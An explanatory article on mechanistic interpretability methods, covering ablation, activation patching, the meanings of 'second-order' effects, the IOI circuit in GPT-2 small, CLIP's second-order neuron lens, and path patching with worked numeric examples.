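# Explaining neural networks by their response to interventions, beyond first-order attribution

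## Interventions, responses and three meanings of second-order

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Engineers design the training process, but training sets the network's millions or billions of numerical weights. Nobody writes down the procedure those weights carry out, so researchers have to reconstruct it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, test the proposal, and look for better parts or a better proposal if the test fails.

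The usual way to test whether part of a network matters is to intervene on it. A researcher runs the network on some input, overwrites the part's activation (the numbers it has just computed), lets everything after it compute as usual, and measures the response, which is the change in the output or in some later internal state. If the output gets worse, the part presumably mattered. But later parts also change because they take in the altered numbers, sometimes adding to the damage and sometimes offsetting it, and two parts that each look dispensable when tested alone can be indispensable as a pair.

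First-order attribution takes the least compute. It scores each part of the network separately, assuming that the rest of the network stays fixed or responds in proportion to the change. Methods that go further are often called "second-order", a term with at least three meanings in the literature.

### How a transformer adds up its output

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the residual stream is only a running sum. It begins as the token's embedding, the vector that stands for the token, and every layer adds its own output to it. Interpretability researchers say that a layer "reads" from the stream by applying a linear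 map to it and "writes" to the stream by adding a vector. What a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the stream at the last position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Layers come in two kinds. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head computes how much weight to give each earlier token, takes a weighted average of the information it reads from those tokens, and writes the result at the current position. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads of a layer work independently and that their outputs are added together. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, each of which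 computes a single number and passes it through a nonlinear function.

A component is any part of a network that a researcher can change separately, such as an attention head, an MLP neuron, a whole layer or a learned feature (a direction in activation space that another algorithm has found). Heads and neurons are convenient units because the architecture already defines them, but they may not be the right ones. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations span more than one layer. A precise measurement of one head can therefore still reflect a mixture of functions.

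The sum in the residual stream is linear, but the components that read from it are not. Attention uses a softmax, neurons apply nonlinear functions, and normalisation rescales the stream before each layer reads it and again before the unembedding. Attention would be nonlinear even without the softmax, because each head computes both its weights and its values from the stream and then multiplies them. Responses would be strictly proportional to the intervention only if the attention weights and the normalisation scale stayed fixed and the neurons were linear.

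### Ablation and activation patching

The oldest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's information. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, object that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the average activation as a constant offset, so zeroing it can do damage unrelated to the information being removed. They also found the results noisy in practice. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a dataset, which deletes whatever varies across that dataset and keeps whatever is constant. For a head that outputs names, averaging over many sentences erases which name it was but preserves the fact that it was a name. Resample ablation replaces the activation with the one the component takes on some other input. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra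 Effect*, found that individual replacements gave widely scattered effects, so they averaged over replacements from 15 alternative prompts.

Activation patching narrows the question by taking the replacement activation from a carefully chosen input. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the method with two prompts and three runs. The first run records the model's activations on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris". The second uses "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", the inserted activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names.

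What such an experiment can find depends on the choice of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts locates components that treat Merkel and Biden differently. It misses any component that detects that the answer should be a country, because that component does the same thing on both prompts. This helps when a researcher wants to hold everything else constant, but it is easy to forget when reading the results.

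By convention, the clean input is a prompt on which the model shows the behaviour under study, and the corrupted input is a matched prompt altered so that the model does not. Noising means patching corrupted activations into a clean run to see which ones break the behaviour. Denoising means patching clean activations into a corrupted run to see which ones restore it.

Most experiments measure the output by a logit difference, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a competing answer. This difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so a logit difference of 3.56 means the right answer is about 35 times as likely as the competing one. A single logit means little by itself because adding the same constant to all the logits leaves every probability unchanged.

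### Direct, indirect and total effects

An overwritten activation can affect the output by several routes, which McGrath and colleagues distinguish using three terms from the theory of causation. The total effect is the change in output when everything downstream recomputes, which is what an ordinary ablation measures. The direct effect is the change in output when the researcher changes the component but holds every other component at its original value, so that the change reaches the unembedding only through the residual stream. The indirect effect is the change in output when the component's own contribution stays at its original value but the components after it take the values they would have had under the intervention.

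In a toy network, an early component writes the number a, a later component reads it and writes b = 3a, and the output is y = a + 2b. Raising a by 1 has a direct effect of 1 on y, an indirect effect of 6 through the later component, and a total effect of 7. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total because the network is linear, but they need not do so in a real transformer. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows, for example, that noising and denoising the same component give different quantities, called NIE and PIE, which differ by an interaction term, INT.

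A transformer's architecture also limits which components can directly affect the next-token prediction, because the unembedding uses only the residual stream at the last position. A component active at an earlier position can influence that prediction only if a later attention head moves its information to the last position. When later components compensate for part of the damage from an ablation, which is known as self-repair, the total effect can be smaller than the direct effect.

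### First-order attribution in its two forms

One common form of first-order attribution is the direct contribution. The final stream is a sum of component outputs, so a researcher can multiply each output by the unembedding to find how much it adds to the logit difference. The normalisation scale must stay at its value from the unmodified run so that the calculation is linear. The result leaves out any effect the component has through later components. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) calls this the first-order effect of a component, and other researchers call the procedure the logit lens.

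The other form multiplies a gradient by a change in activation. Write M for the output measure, a for the component's activation on one input, and a + δ for its activation on the matched input. Activation patching would measure M(a + δ) − M(a) by running the model. Attribution patching estimates the same difference as

∇M · δ

where ∇M is the vector of first derivatives of M with respect to the activation. The attraction is cost. Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, whereas one backward pass, the routine that also computes gradients in training, yields the derivatives for all components together. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, note that broad surveys of large models depend on this shortcut for that reason, and keep real interventions for a short list of candidates.

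The direct contribution and the gradient are both called attribution, but they measure different things. In the toy network, the direct contribution of a, which ignores every later component, is 1 per unit. The gradient is 7 because it includes all the later components, assuming that each responds linearly.

### What "second-order" can mean

In one usage, the order is the number of components on a path. Elhage and colleagues show that a transformer with fixed attention weights and no MLPs can be expanded into a sum of end-to-end paths. One path runs straight from the token embedding to the unembedding, others pass through one attention head, and the rest pass through two or more in succession. A second-order path effect is the part of a component's effect that passes through one further layer of components before the output. Gandelsman and colleagues use the term in this sense for the effect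 that neurons in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, have on the output through later attention heads. This usage describes the route by which a component affects the output and doesn't require nonlinearity. The toy network above has a path effect of 6, although its second derivatives are zero everywhere.

Calculus supplies another usage. A smooth function has a Taylor expansion around its starting point, and the gradient term is only its beginning:

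M(a + δ) ≈ M(a) + ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the output curves as the activation changes. Second-order here refers to correcting the error this curvature causes in the straight-line estimate. For example, if y = a² and a = 1, the derivative is 2, so the first-order estimate is that setting a to 0 lowers y by 2. The true fall is 1, and the curvature term, ½ · 2 · (−1)² = +1, makes up the difference exactly. This example involves only one component, with no path through any other. Zhang and Wang use the term in this sense when they call their method a second-order correction.

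In a third usage, second-order means pairwise. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines the second-order term for two components as the effect of ablating both minus the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. If this interaction is zero, a researcher can predict the effect of removing the pair by adding the components' separate scores. If it is large, the importance of one component depends on the state of the other, which separate scores don't show.

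The calculus sense and the pairwise sense overlap. When a researcher changes components A and B together, the quadratic part of the expansion splits into

½ δ_AᵀH_AA δ_A + ½ δ_BᵀH_BB δ_B + δ_AᵀH_AB δ_B

The first two terms are the curvature of each component alone, which the separate measurements also include. Only the last term, the cross term, is new when both components change. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an exact version for the interaction between a component and everything that bypasses it in the residual stream. This interaction equals a cross term whose Hessian is averaged over the region between the measured states. It is zero when the downstream computation is affine (linear plus a constant) in that region.

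The averaging matters because curvature at the starting point may not reflect how the function behaves further away. Consider y = max(0, a + b − 1) at a = b = 1, where y = 1. Near that point the function is a plane, so its second derivatives are zero. Removing either input by setting it to zero lowers y by 1, but removing both also lowers y by only 1, not the 2 obtained by adding the separate effects. The interaction is +1, and it comes entirely from the kink at a + b = 1, which the joint removal crosses. An interaction measured by intervening is therefore related to a cross term computed from derivatives at one point, but the two can disagree, and the disagreement tends to grow with the size of the intervention.

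### An example with two redundant inputs

Scoring inputs separately can fail completely, as the function y = a + b − ab shows at a = b = 1. There, y = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, but the derivative with respect to a is 1 − b = 0, and the derivative with respect to b is 1 − a = 0. Gradient times change therefore gives both inputs a score of zero.

The effect of ablating either input alone matches its first-order estimate exactly. Setting a to 0 leaves y = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and setting b to 0 also leaves y at 1. A researcher who checked the estimates against these single ablations would therefore find no error. However, setting both inputs to 0 lowers y from 1 to 0.

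Now add the second-order terms. The second derivative with respect to a alone is 0, and so is the one with respect to b alone, which means that correcting each input for its own curvature changes nothing. The mixed derivative is −1. With both changes equal to −1, the expansion reads

y ≈ 1 + 0 + 0 − (−1)(−1) = 0

which is the true value, and exact, since the function has no terms of higher order. The whole effect sits in the cross term.

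For inputs that are either 0 or 1, this function is the logical OR, which is 1 if at least one input is 1. Heimersheim and Nanda use OR and AND gates to explain why noising and denoising can point to different components. At a = b = 0, y is 0 and both derivatives are 1. Restoring either input alone raises y to 1, so both look important, but adding their effects predicts 2 for the pair when the true value is 1. The interaction is −1 from either starting point, but the sum of the separate effects is too low when starting from a = b = 1 and too high when starting from a = b = 0. An AND gate, y = ab, reverses this pattern. Removing either input from a = b = 1 reduces the output to 0, while restoring only one input from a = b = 0 has no effect.

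The function can also be written y = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where the product is zero whenever either input keeps its original value of 1. Interventions on one input at a time always leave the other at 1, so their results fit the constant function y = 1 just as well. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) generalize this argument to activation patching. If a term is zero at every state the experiment visits, adding it to any hypothesis about the mechanism leaves the predictions for all the data unchanged. More measurements of the same kind cannot distinguish the two hypotheses, so some experiment has to change two variables together.

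Doing this for every pair soon requires a lot of computation. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is still the field's standard test case, has 144 attention heads and therefore 10,296 pairs of heads. Including neurons or groups of three would add many more combinations.

### The IOI task and its circuit

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from a single behaviour of GPT-2 small, indirect object identification (IOI), studied by Wang and colleagues. The model is given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. John is the subject of the last clause, and his name appears twice. Wang and colleagues generated over 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. The model assigned a higher logit to the indirect object than to the subject 99.3% of the time,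 with a mean difference of 3.56. Their ablations used average activations over sentences with three unrelated names, which have the same grammatical structure but no correct answer.

A simple way to solve the task is to collect the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour back from the logits and found 26 attention heads that carry out something close to this procedure. A set of components and connections responsible for a behaviour is called a circuit. The table names each head by its layer and its position within the layer, counting from zero.

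| Group | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same repetition by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry that signal to the last position and turn the name movers away from "John" |
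| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Matter little in the intact model; take over when the name movers are gone |

The 26 heads keep 87% of the full model's logit difference when every other head is mean-ablated. But the account has gaps. It leaves the MLP layers in place without explaining them, and when Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found sets for which the two differed by as much as 3.09. They also chose the eight backup heads using a cut-off of 2% of the effect on logit difference, which they describe as arbitrary. This matters because later studies score their methods by how well they recover those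 eight heads.

Effects in this task only sometimes add. The S-inhibition heads carry two signals about the repeated name, one for its position in the sentence and one for its identity. Patching in a reversed position signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, and patching in a reversed identity signal lowered it from 3.55 to 1.77. Adding the two changes predicts a fall of 6.32 when both signals are reversed. The measured fall was 6.71, so the interaction is only about −0.4. The MLP layers look far more like the OR gate. Removing any one layer after the first does little harm, but removing all the layers after the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1, which means the wrong name gets the higher logit.

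The same is true of the name movers, which write the answer more strongly than any other heads. Ablating all three at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. Gong and colleagues later ablated the three name movers and the eight backups together, and the combined effect was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

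## A neuron's effect through later attention heads

Because of the backup heads in GPT-2 small, ablating only the name movers doesn't show how important they are. Ablating neurons in CLIP has the same problem, and measuring their direct contributions doesn't solve it. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that turns a text into a vector in the same space. Training makes the vectors of matching images and texts point in similar directions. To classify an image, a user encodes a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" for each candidate class and picks the class whose vector is most similar to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on those classes.

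The image network is usually a vision transformer. It cuts the image into patches, gives each patch a token, and adds one more token, the class token. After the last layer, a projection matrix P maps the class token's residual stream into the shared space, and the network discards the other tokens. A neuron therefore affects the output directly only through what it writes at the class token, not through its activity on patches, and this direct effect varies little from image to image. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, replaced the direct contributions of all the MLP layers at once with their averages over ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy fell from 70.2% to 67.0% in the smallest of three CLIP models and by less than two percentage points in the other two. The direct effects that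 mattered for classification came almost entirely from the last four attention layers.

Ablating a neuron and letting the network recompute also reveals little, because many neurons encode the same concept and later components compensate for the loss of any one of them. Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) therefore measure only the part of a neuron's effect that passes through a later attention head and then directly to the output. They call this the second-order lens.

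### Deriving the formula

On a given image I, a neuron computes one number at each token i, its activation p_i. The MLP layer multiplies p_i by a fixed vector w, the neuron's column in the layer's output matrix, and adds the product p_i w to the residual stream at token i.

Now take an attention head h in a later layer. Its output at the class token is

Σ_i a_i^h W^h z_i

where z_i is the stream at token i, a_i^h is the weight that the class token gives to token i, and W^h is the head's value-output matrix, which combines how the head reads a token with how it writes the result. The stream z_i is a sum, and p_i w is one of its terms. As long as the attention weights keep the values they have on this image, the head's output is linear in z_i, so the neuron's share of it is Σ_i a_i^h W^h p_i w. Multiplying by P carries this share into the output space. Adding up the shares for every head in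 every later layer gives the neuron's second-order effect:

φ(I) = Σ_h [Σ_i a_i^h p_i] · [P W^h w]

The first bracket is a number that depends on the image. It is the neuron's activation averaged over the tokens, weighted by the head's attention. The second bracket is a vector that depends only on the trained weights.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on one patch and 0 everywhere else. A head that gives this patch half of its attention adds 2 times its fixed vector to the output, and a head that gives the patch a tenth adds 0.4 times its own vector. If no later head attended to the patch, φ would be zero however strongly the neuron fired.

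### Experiments on ViT-B-32

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the formula mainly on ViT-B-32, a 12-layer CLIP model from OpenAI. They averaged each neuron's φ over about 5,000 ImageNet training images. Then they replaced the φ of every neuron in a layer with these averages and measured how accurately the altered image vectors classified the validation images. Accuracy fell most when they did this to layers 8 to 10, which come just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects, layers 9 to 11. In the larger ViT-L-14, the drops were smaller and spread over more layers.

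Substituting the average only on the 100 images where a neuron's φ was largest lowered accuracy significantly, but substituting it on all the images where φ was not large left accuracy almost unchanged. By this measure, a typical neuron has a significant effect on less than 2% of images.

The effects are also simpler than they could be under the formula. A neuron has a separate fixed vector for each later head, so φ could point in many directions, depending on which heads attend to the tokens where the neuron fires. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced φ with x(I) r + b, where r is one direction per neuron, x(I) is a number that depends on the image, and b is a constant, and accuracy barely changed. They set r to the first principal component of the neuron's largest effects, which is the direction along which those vectors vary most.

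For layer 9, they compared φ with what they call the indirect effect, which is the change in the output when they replace a neuron's activation with its average and recompute the rest of the network. This change includes the neuron's direct contribution, so it corresponds to the total effect defined earlier.

| Effect averaged out, all layer-9 neurons | What recomputes | Accuracy afterwards | Variance explained by the first principal component |
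|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order | Nothing | 29.6% | 48.2% |
| Indirect (total) | Everything after the neurons | 52.3% | 11.0% |

48.2% is much higher than 11.0%, but it leaves more than half of the variance unexplained. The one-direction approximation hardly lowers accuracy, so most of what it discards presumably makes little difference to ImageNet labels, though it could matter for another use of the same image vectors.

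### What the ablation test establishes

The second-order ablation takes the sum from an unaltered run, replaces one set of terms with their averages, and classifies the result, without overwriting any neuron. Overwriting the neurons during a run would give the same result only if the researcher held every later attention weight, normalisation scale and MLP output at its original value and let each head's altered output reach only the final projection. Under those conditions, φ is a causal effect along one kind of path. The drop to 29.6% shows that the layer-9 terms carry information about the class that the other terms, at their values in that run, do not replace.

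It does not show that the model would classify so badly if the neurons stopped varying. The relevant figure for that is 52.3%. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two figures to self-repair. That is probably a large part of it, but the two tests differ in other ways too. When the neurons' activations are averaged, attention weights and later MLPs also change for reasons unrelated to self-repair. Averaging a neuron's activations also does not make its φ constant, because the attention weights in the formula still vary with the image. The second-order test removes that variation.

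*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) shows how much a component's contribution to an unaltered run can differ from its causal importance. The method starts from the logit of the model's answer and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each step among the earlier components that contributed. It holds the attention weights and MLP neuron activations at their values from the run. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, components in layer 0 received high credit on every prompt. On matched control prompts without the repeated name, the components that Wang and colleagues identified in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the layer-0 components hardly changed. The layer-0 components behave like a constant offset that contributes a lot to every answer and has little to do with this task.

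With mean-ablation, the second-order lens avoids the simplest version of this mistake, because only the part of φ that varies between images is removed. However, the network could still compensate for the loss of a contribution that varies between images.

### From directions to words

A neuron's direction r lies in the space that CLIP's images and texts share, so a weighted sum of text vectors can approximate it. Gandelsman and colleagues find this sum with orthogonal matching pursuit. The algorithm picks the text that best matches r, then the text that best matches what remains unexplained, and so on up to a set number of texts. They drew the texts from the 10,000 or 30,000 most common English words, or from about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT wrote. For one layer-9 neuron, the strongest common words are "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the strongest description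 mentions a stretch limousine, so the neuron writes towards both boats and cars. Many neurons mix concepts in this way, and researchers call them polysemantic.

The reader sees only the top few words of a longer list. Accuracy approached its original level with 128 texts per neuron, but 128 vectors chosen from tens of thousands can approximate many directions, including ones with no simple meaning. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the words describe the neuron.

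One of them locates objects in images. For a given class name, Gandelsman and colleagues chose the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions had the largest dot products, positive or negative, with the text vector. They averaged these neurons' activations at each patch and marked the patches above a threshold as the object. This labelled 78.1% of pixels correctly, against 76.5% for the team's earlier method based on the direct effects of attention heads and 69.6% for raw attention weights. Neurons whose directions match "dog" therefore tend to fire where the dog is, which the derivation of r does not guarantee. But the improvement over the earlier method is small, and the test uses only where neurons fire, so it provides little evidence about whether they act through the later heads.

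The adversarial-image test is better evidence because the whole network runs with nothing held fixed. Gandelsman and colleagues tried to produce images that CLIP would misclassify, such as dogs it would label as deer. They selected the 100 neurons whose directions best separated the two classes and collected the words with the largest weights in those neurons' decompositions, leaving out synonyms of "deer". A language model wrote image descriptions that combined these words with a dog, and an image generator drew them. If the neurons do confuse the concepts in their word lists, the extra objects should push CLIP towards the wrong answer.

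With words drawn from the neurons' second-order effects, an average of 22.7 out of 100 dog pictures fooled the classifier. The average fell to 6.3 with words from the neurons' total effects, 3.3 with the words closest to the difference between the two classes, and 0.3 with words from random neurons. For ships misclassified as trucks, the second-order words succeeded 5.7 times and the alternatives never did. Results for other pairs were less clear. CLIP misclassified birds as frogs 8.0 times with the second-order words and 5.0 times with the closest words, but the standard deviations were 4.5 and 2.9 over only three repetitions. On every task, most of the pictures failed to fool CLIP, so the word lists identify real weaknesses but do not reliably predict which images will trigger them.

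### Separating the heads

Summing a neuron's effects through all later heads can hide differences between the heads. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) applies the same idea to versions of CLIP whose image network is convolutional and ends in a single attention layer. No component comes after that layer, so every route from a neuron in the last convolutional block to the output passes through exactly one head. The contributions of all neuron–head pairs add up to the whole output, and the calculation holds only the attention weights fixed.

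Bu and Gandelsman report that one direction per neuron–head pair reproduces the original accuracy of 70.7%. The formula almost guarantees this, since each pair contributes a number times a fixed vector. Their result for whole neurons is more informative. Accuracy fell to 66.9% with one direction per neuron and reached only 70.0% with four, evidently because different heads carry the same neuron's signal in different directions.

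The pairs are also sparser than the neurons. Keeping a fixed 20% of them and replacing the rest with their averages lowered accuracy by only about 5%. One neuron responds to butterflies in general, but its contribution through one head is largest for clothing with butterflies on it. Some pairs still mix unrelated concepts, as whole neurons do.

### What the formula leaves out

The most serious omission in Gandelsman and colleagues' formula is that it holds the attention weights fixed. A neuron's output enters the queries and keys of later heads as well as their values, so it can change where those heads attend. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work. In the IOI circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads work by redirecting the name movers' attention, and a formula that followed only values would miss that effect.

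The same gap appears in work on language models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces a model's MLP layers with a trained substitute built from learned features, then freezes the attention weights and the normalisation scale for one prompt. In the resulting graph, the edge from a feature to an output logit is a close counterpart of the second-order effect. It sums the routes that run through the residual stream and the heads' value-output matrices without passing through another MLP, but it also includes the direct route and chains of several heads. When the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had minimal influence on the answer in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by shaping the attention weights, which the method freezes. Later that year, *Tracing Attention Computation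 Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended these graphs to explain the attention weights in terms of interactions between features.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) use the weights to estimate a feature's effect through queries and keys. They multiply the vector that a learned feature writes to the stream by the query and key matrices of every head in the next layer. In Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, this participation in attention peaks in the middle layers, so a value-only analysis would probably miss the most there. In Gemma-2, those layers also have the fewest features that Liu and Deng could tie to a coherent set of tokens. The measure covers only the next layer and treats the feature's vector in isolation. It indicates how strongly a feature could change a head's attention, but the actual change depends on everything else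 in the stream.

Chen and colleagues follow all three inputs of a head on individual prompts, giving queries, keys and values a third of the credit each. The equal split is a convention, but they report that their results are stable under other choices. Their method identified the S-inhibition heads as the strongest query-side input to the name movers on IOI, which agrees with the results of Wang and colleagues' interventions.

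The formula also omits every route through a later MLP and every chain of two or more heads, so it misses some ways neurons can affect one another. Gandelsman and colleagues point out that a neuron writing towards "dog" may not activate because another neuron is writing towards "frog", which could make their adversarial images less effective.

The Jacobian lens, a method from 2026, includes all of these routes but is not exact. According to *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026), it takes the derivatives of the final layer's stream with respect to the stream at an intermediate layer, averages them over many prompts, and applies the unembedding. The derivatives cover later MLPs, changes in attention and chains of any length. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) applies the lens to vision models as well as language models, and describes the vector it assigns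 to each token as the steepest first-order steering direction across contexts. The lens therefore gives a linear estimate of an average effect, whereas φ is an exact share of the output on one image.

The last simplification is in how normalisation is handled. The formula above omits it, but the experiments include it, using each token's scale from the original run and dividing the leftover constant equally among the neurons. This keeps the scale fixed, although changing a neuron's write also changes the scale. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) calculates this effect for learned features in CLIP's last layer. The gradient of the image–text similarity contains a term for how well the feature matches the text, minus a correction equal to the current similarity times the feature's alignment with the whole image vector. The correction arises because a stronger feature also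 lengthens the image vector, and the similarity score divides by that length. So when an image already matches the text well, strengthening a feature that dominates the image vector can raise the score much less than a fixed-scale calculation suggests.

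## Influence along paths and between internal features

The formula that Gandelsman and colleagues derived for CLIP follows what later heads copy from a neuron, but not how the neuron changes where those heads attend. Path patching can measure both routes. Wang and colleagues introduced it to trace the IOI circuit. To measure the route from one S-inhibition head (the sender) to the query of one name mover (the receiver), they took four steps:

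1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, and record every head's output on both.
2. Run the IOI sentence again with the sender's output taken from the other sentence and every other head frozen at its original output. Record the query that the name mover would compute.
3. Run the IOI sentence a last time with the original activations, overwriting only the name mover's query with the recorded one, and let everything after it recompute.
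4. Compare the logit difference with that of the unmodified model, averaging over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

Freezing the other heads in step 2 blocks every route to the receiver that passes through a third head. The MLP layers and the normalisation still recompute, so a "direct" path may run through MLPs. "Direct" is therefore broader here than in the earlier definition of direct effect, which holds every other component fixed.

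Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits in this way. They found that the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers' queries, the duplicate-token and induction heads affect the S-inhibition heads' values, and the previous-token heads affect the induction heads' keys. A sender can also have opposite effects through different inputs to the same receiver. Duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0, for example, appear to help the right answer through the S-inhibition heads' values and hurt it through their keys, but an ordinary ablation would show only the net effect.

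### Testing a whole set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single routes to any set of paths from input to output. Take a network with two layers and residual connections, which computes A = x + f₀(x) and then y = A + f₁(A). Writing out every occurrence of the input gives

y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

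The subscripts mark four copies of the same input, one for each path through the network. To test whether the second layer uses the first layer's output, a researcher can replace only x₃ with a different input and see whether y changes. Overwriting the output of f₀ would not isolate this effect, because it would also change the term with x₁.

A hypothesis in this framework is a list of paths that matter. All the other paths receive a different input, and the output should stay the same if the hypothesis is right. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measure the average size of any change in the output and convert it to a "proportion explained". The score is 100% if the output never changed and 0% if the hypothesis did no better than assuming that none of the paths under study matter. A bad enough hypothesis can score below zero.

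They used this to test the standard account of induction heads in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. Induction means continuing a repeated sequence. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan". In the standard account, a previous-token head in the first layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it. An induction head in the second layer then attends to the token whose mark matches the current token, and copies the token it attends to. If this account were complete, the induction head's queries and values would depend only on the token at their own position, and its keys only on the previous-token head.

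On ordinary web text, the claim about values explained 64.1% of the effect that the model's two induction heads had on the loss (the model's prediction error). The claim about queries explained 48.7%, the claim about keys 53.3%, and all three together 28.2%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then added paths to account for the induction heads also reading information about a token after first-layer heads have processed it, and matching on up to three recent tokens instead of one. With these paths added, the combined claims explained 55.2%.

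To find what was still missing, they looked at individual tokens where the patched and original models disagreed. One of the two heads raised the probability of words merely because they had appeared before, whether or not the preceding words matched. Including the paths for this behavior raised the score to 73.5%. The standard account identified real parts of the mechanism but left out most of what these two heads do on ordinary text.

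A high score can also be misleading, because it shows only that the listed paths are sufficient. If a behaviour depends on a majority vote among identical components, any list that contains a majority explains it perfectly, and the other components look unimportant. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-" and found that 8 of its 144 heads were enough for a score of 98.0%, but the other 136 heads may still perform the same function.

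They also point out that errors in opposite directions on different sentences could cancel in the 87% figure for the IOI circuit, because Wang and colleagues compared the circuit's average logit difference with the full model's.

### Dividing the output exactly among paths

Path patching changes one path, or one set of paths, while the others keep their original values. In a nonlinear network the result depends on those values, so the effects of separate paths need not add up to anything. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, propose a score that always adds up. It compares the input with a baseline, such as an all-zero image, and moves from one to the other in a straight line, with α running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For a path from an input x through units h₁ and h₂ to the output y,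 the contribution is

C = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂h₂) (∂h₂/∂h₁) (∂h₁/∂x) (dx/dα) dα

Each factor is the derivative of one unit with respect to the unit just before it on the path. Their product is the rate at which y changes along this path at a given α, and the integral adds up that change over the full range of α.

By the chain rule, the products for all paths sum to the total rate at which y changes with α. Integrating that rate gives exactly the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. In a network without connections that skip layers, every path crosses each layer at one neuron, so summing the paths through a neuron gives that neuron's contribution, and summing the contributions of all neurons in a layer gives the output difference. The sum over an input pixel's paths equals the pixel's score under Integrated Gradients, an older attribution method. Liu and colleagues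 note that their path score is equivalent to a measure from 2020 called influence paths. They add a proof that the score sums correctly at every level and a way to search for the largest paths.

They illustrate the score with y = a + b − ab, the smooth OR function discussed earlier, and make the product a separate unit, c = ab. Let the baseline be a = b = 0 and the input a = b = 1, so that a = b = α along the line. The direct path from a to y has a derivative of 1 throughout, so it contributes 1. The path through the product has the derivative −1 from c to y and the derivative b = α from a to c. Its contribution is

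∫₀¹ (−1)(α) dα = −½

The total for a is therefore ½. By symmetry b also gets ½, so the two scores sum to the output of 1. The gradient at a = b = 1 and the ablation of either input alone both gave a score of zero.

Path patching gives different numbers for the same four paths, depending on whether the researcher removes one path from the full state or adds one path to the baseline.

| Path | Effect when the other paths are on | Effect when the other paths are off | Path contribution |
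|---|---|---|---|
| a → y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b → y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a → c → y | −1 | 0 | −½ |
| b → c → y | −1 | 0 | −½ |
| Sum (true value: 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 |

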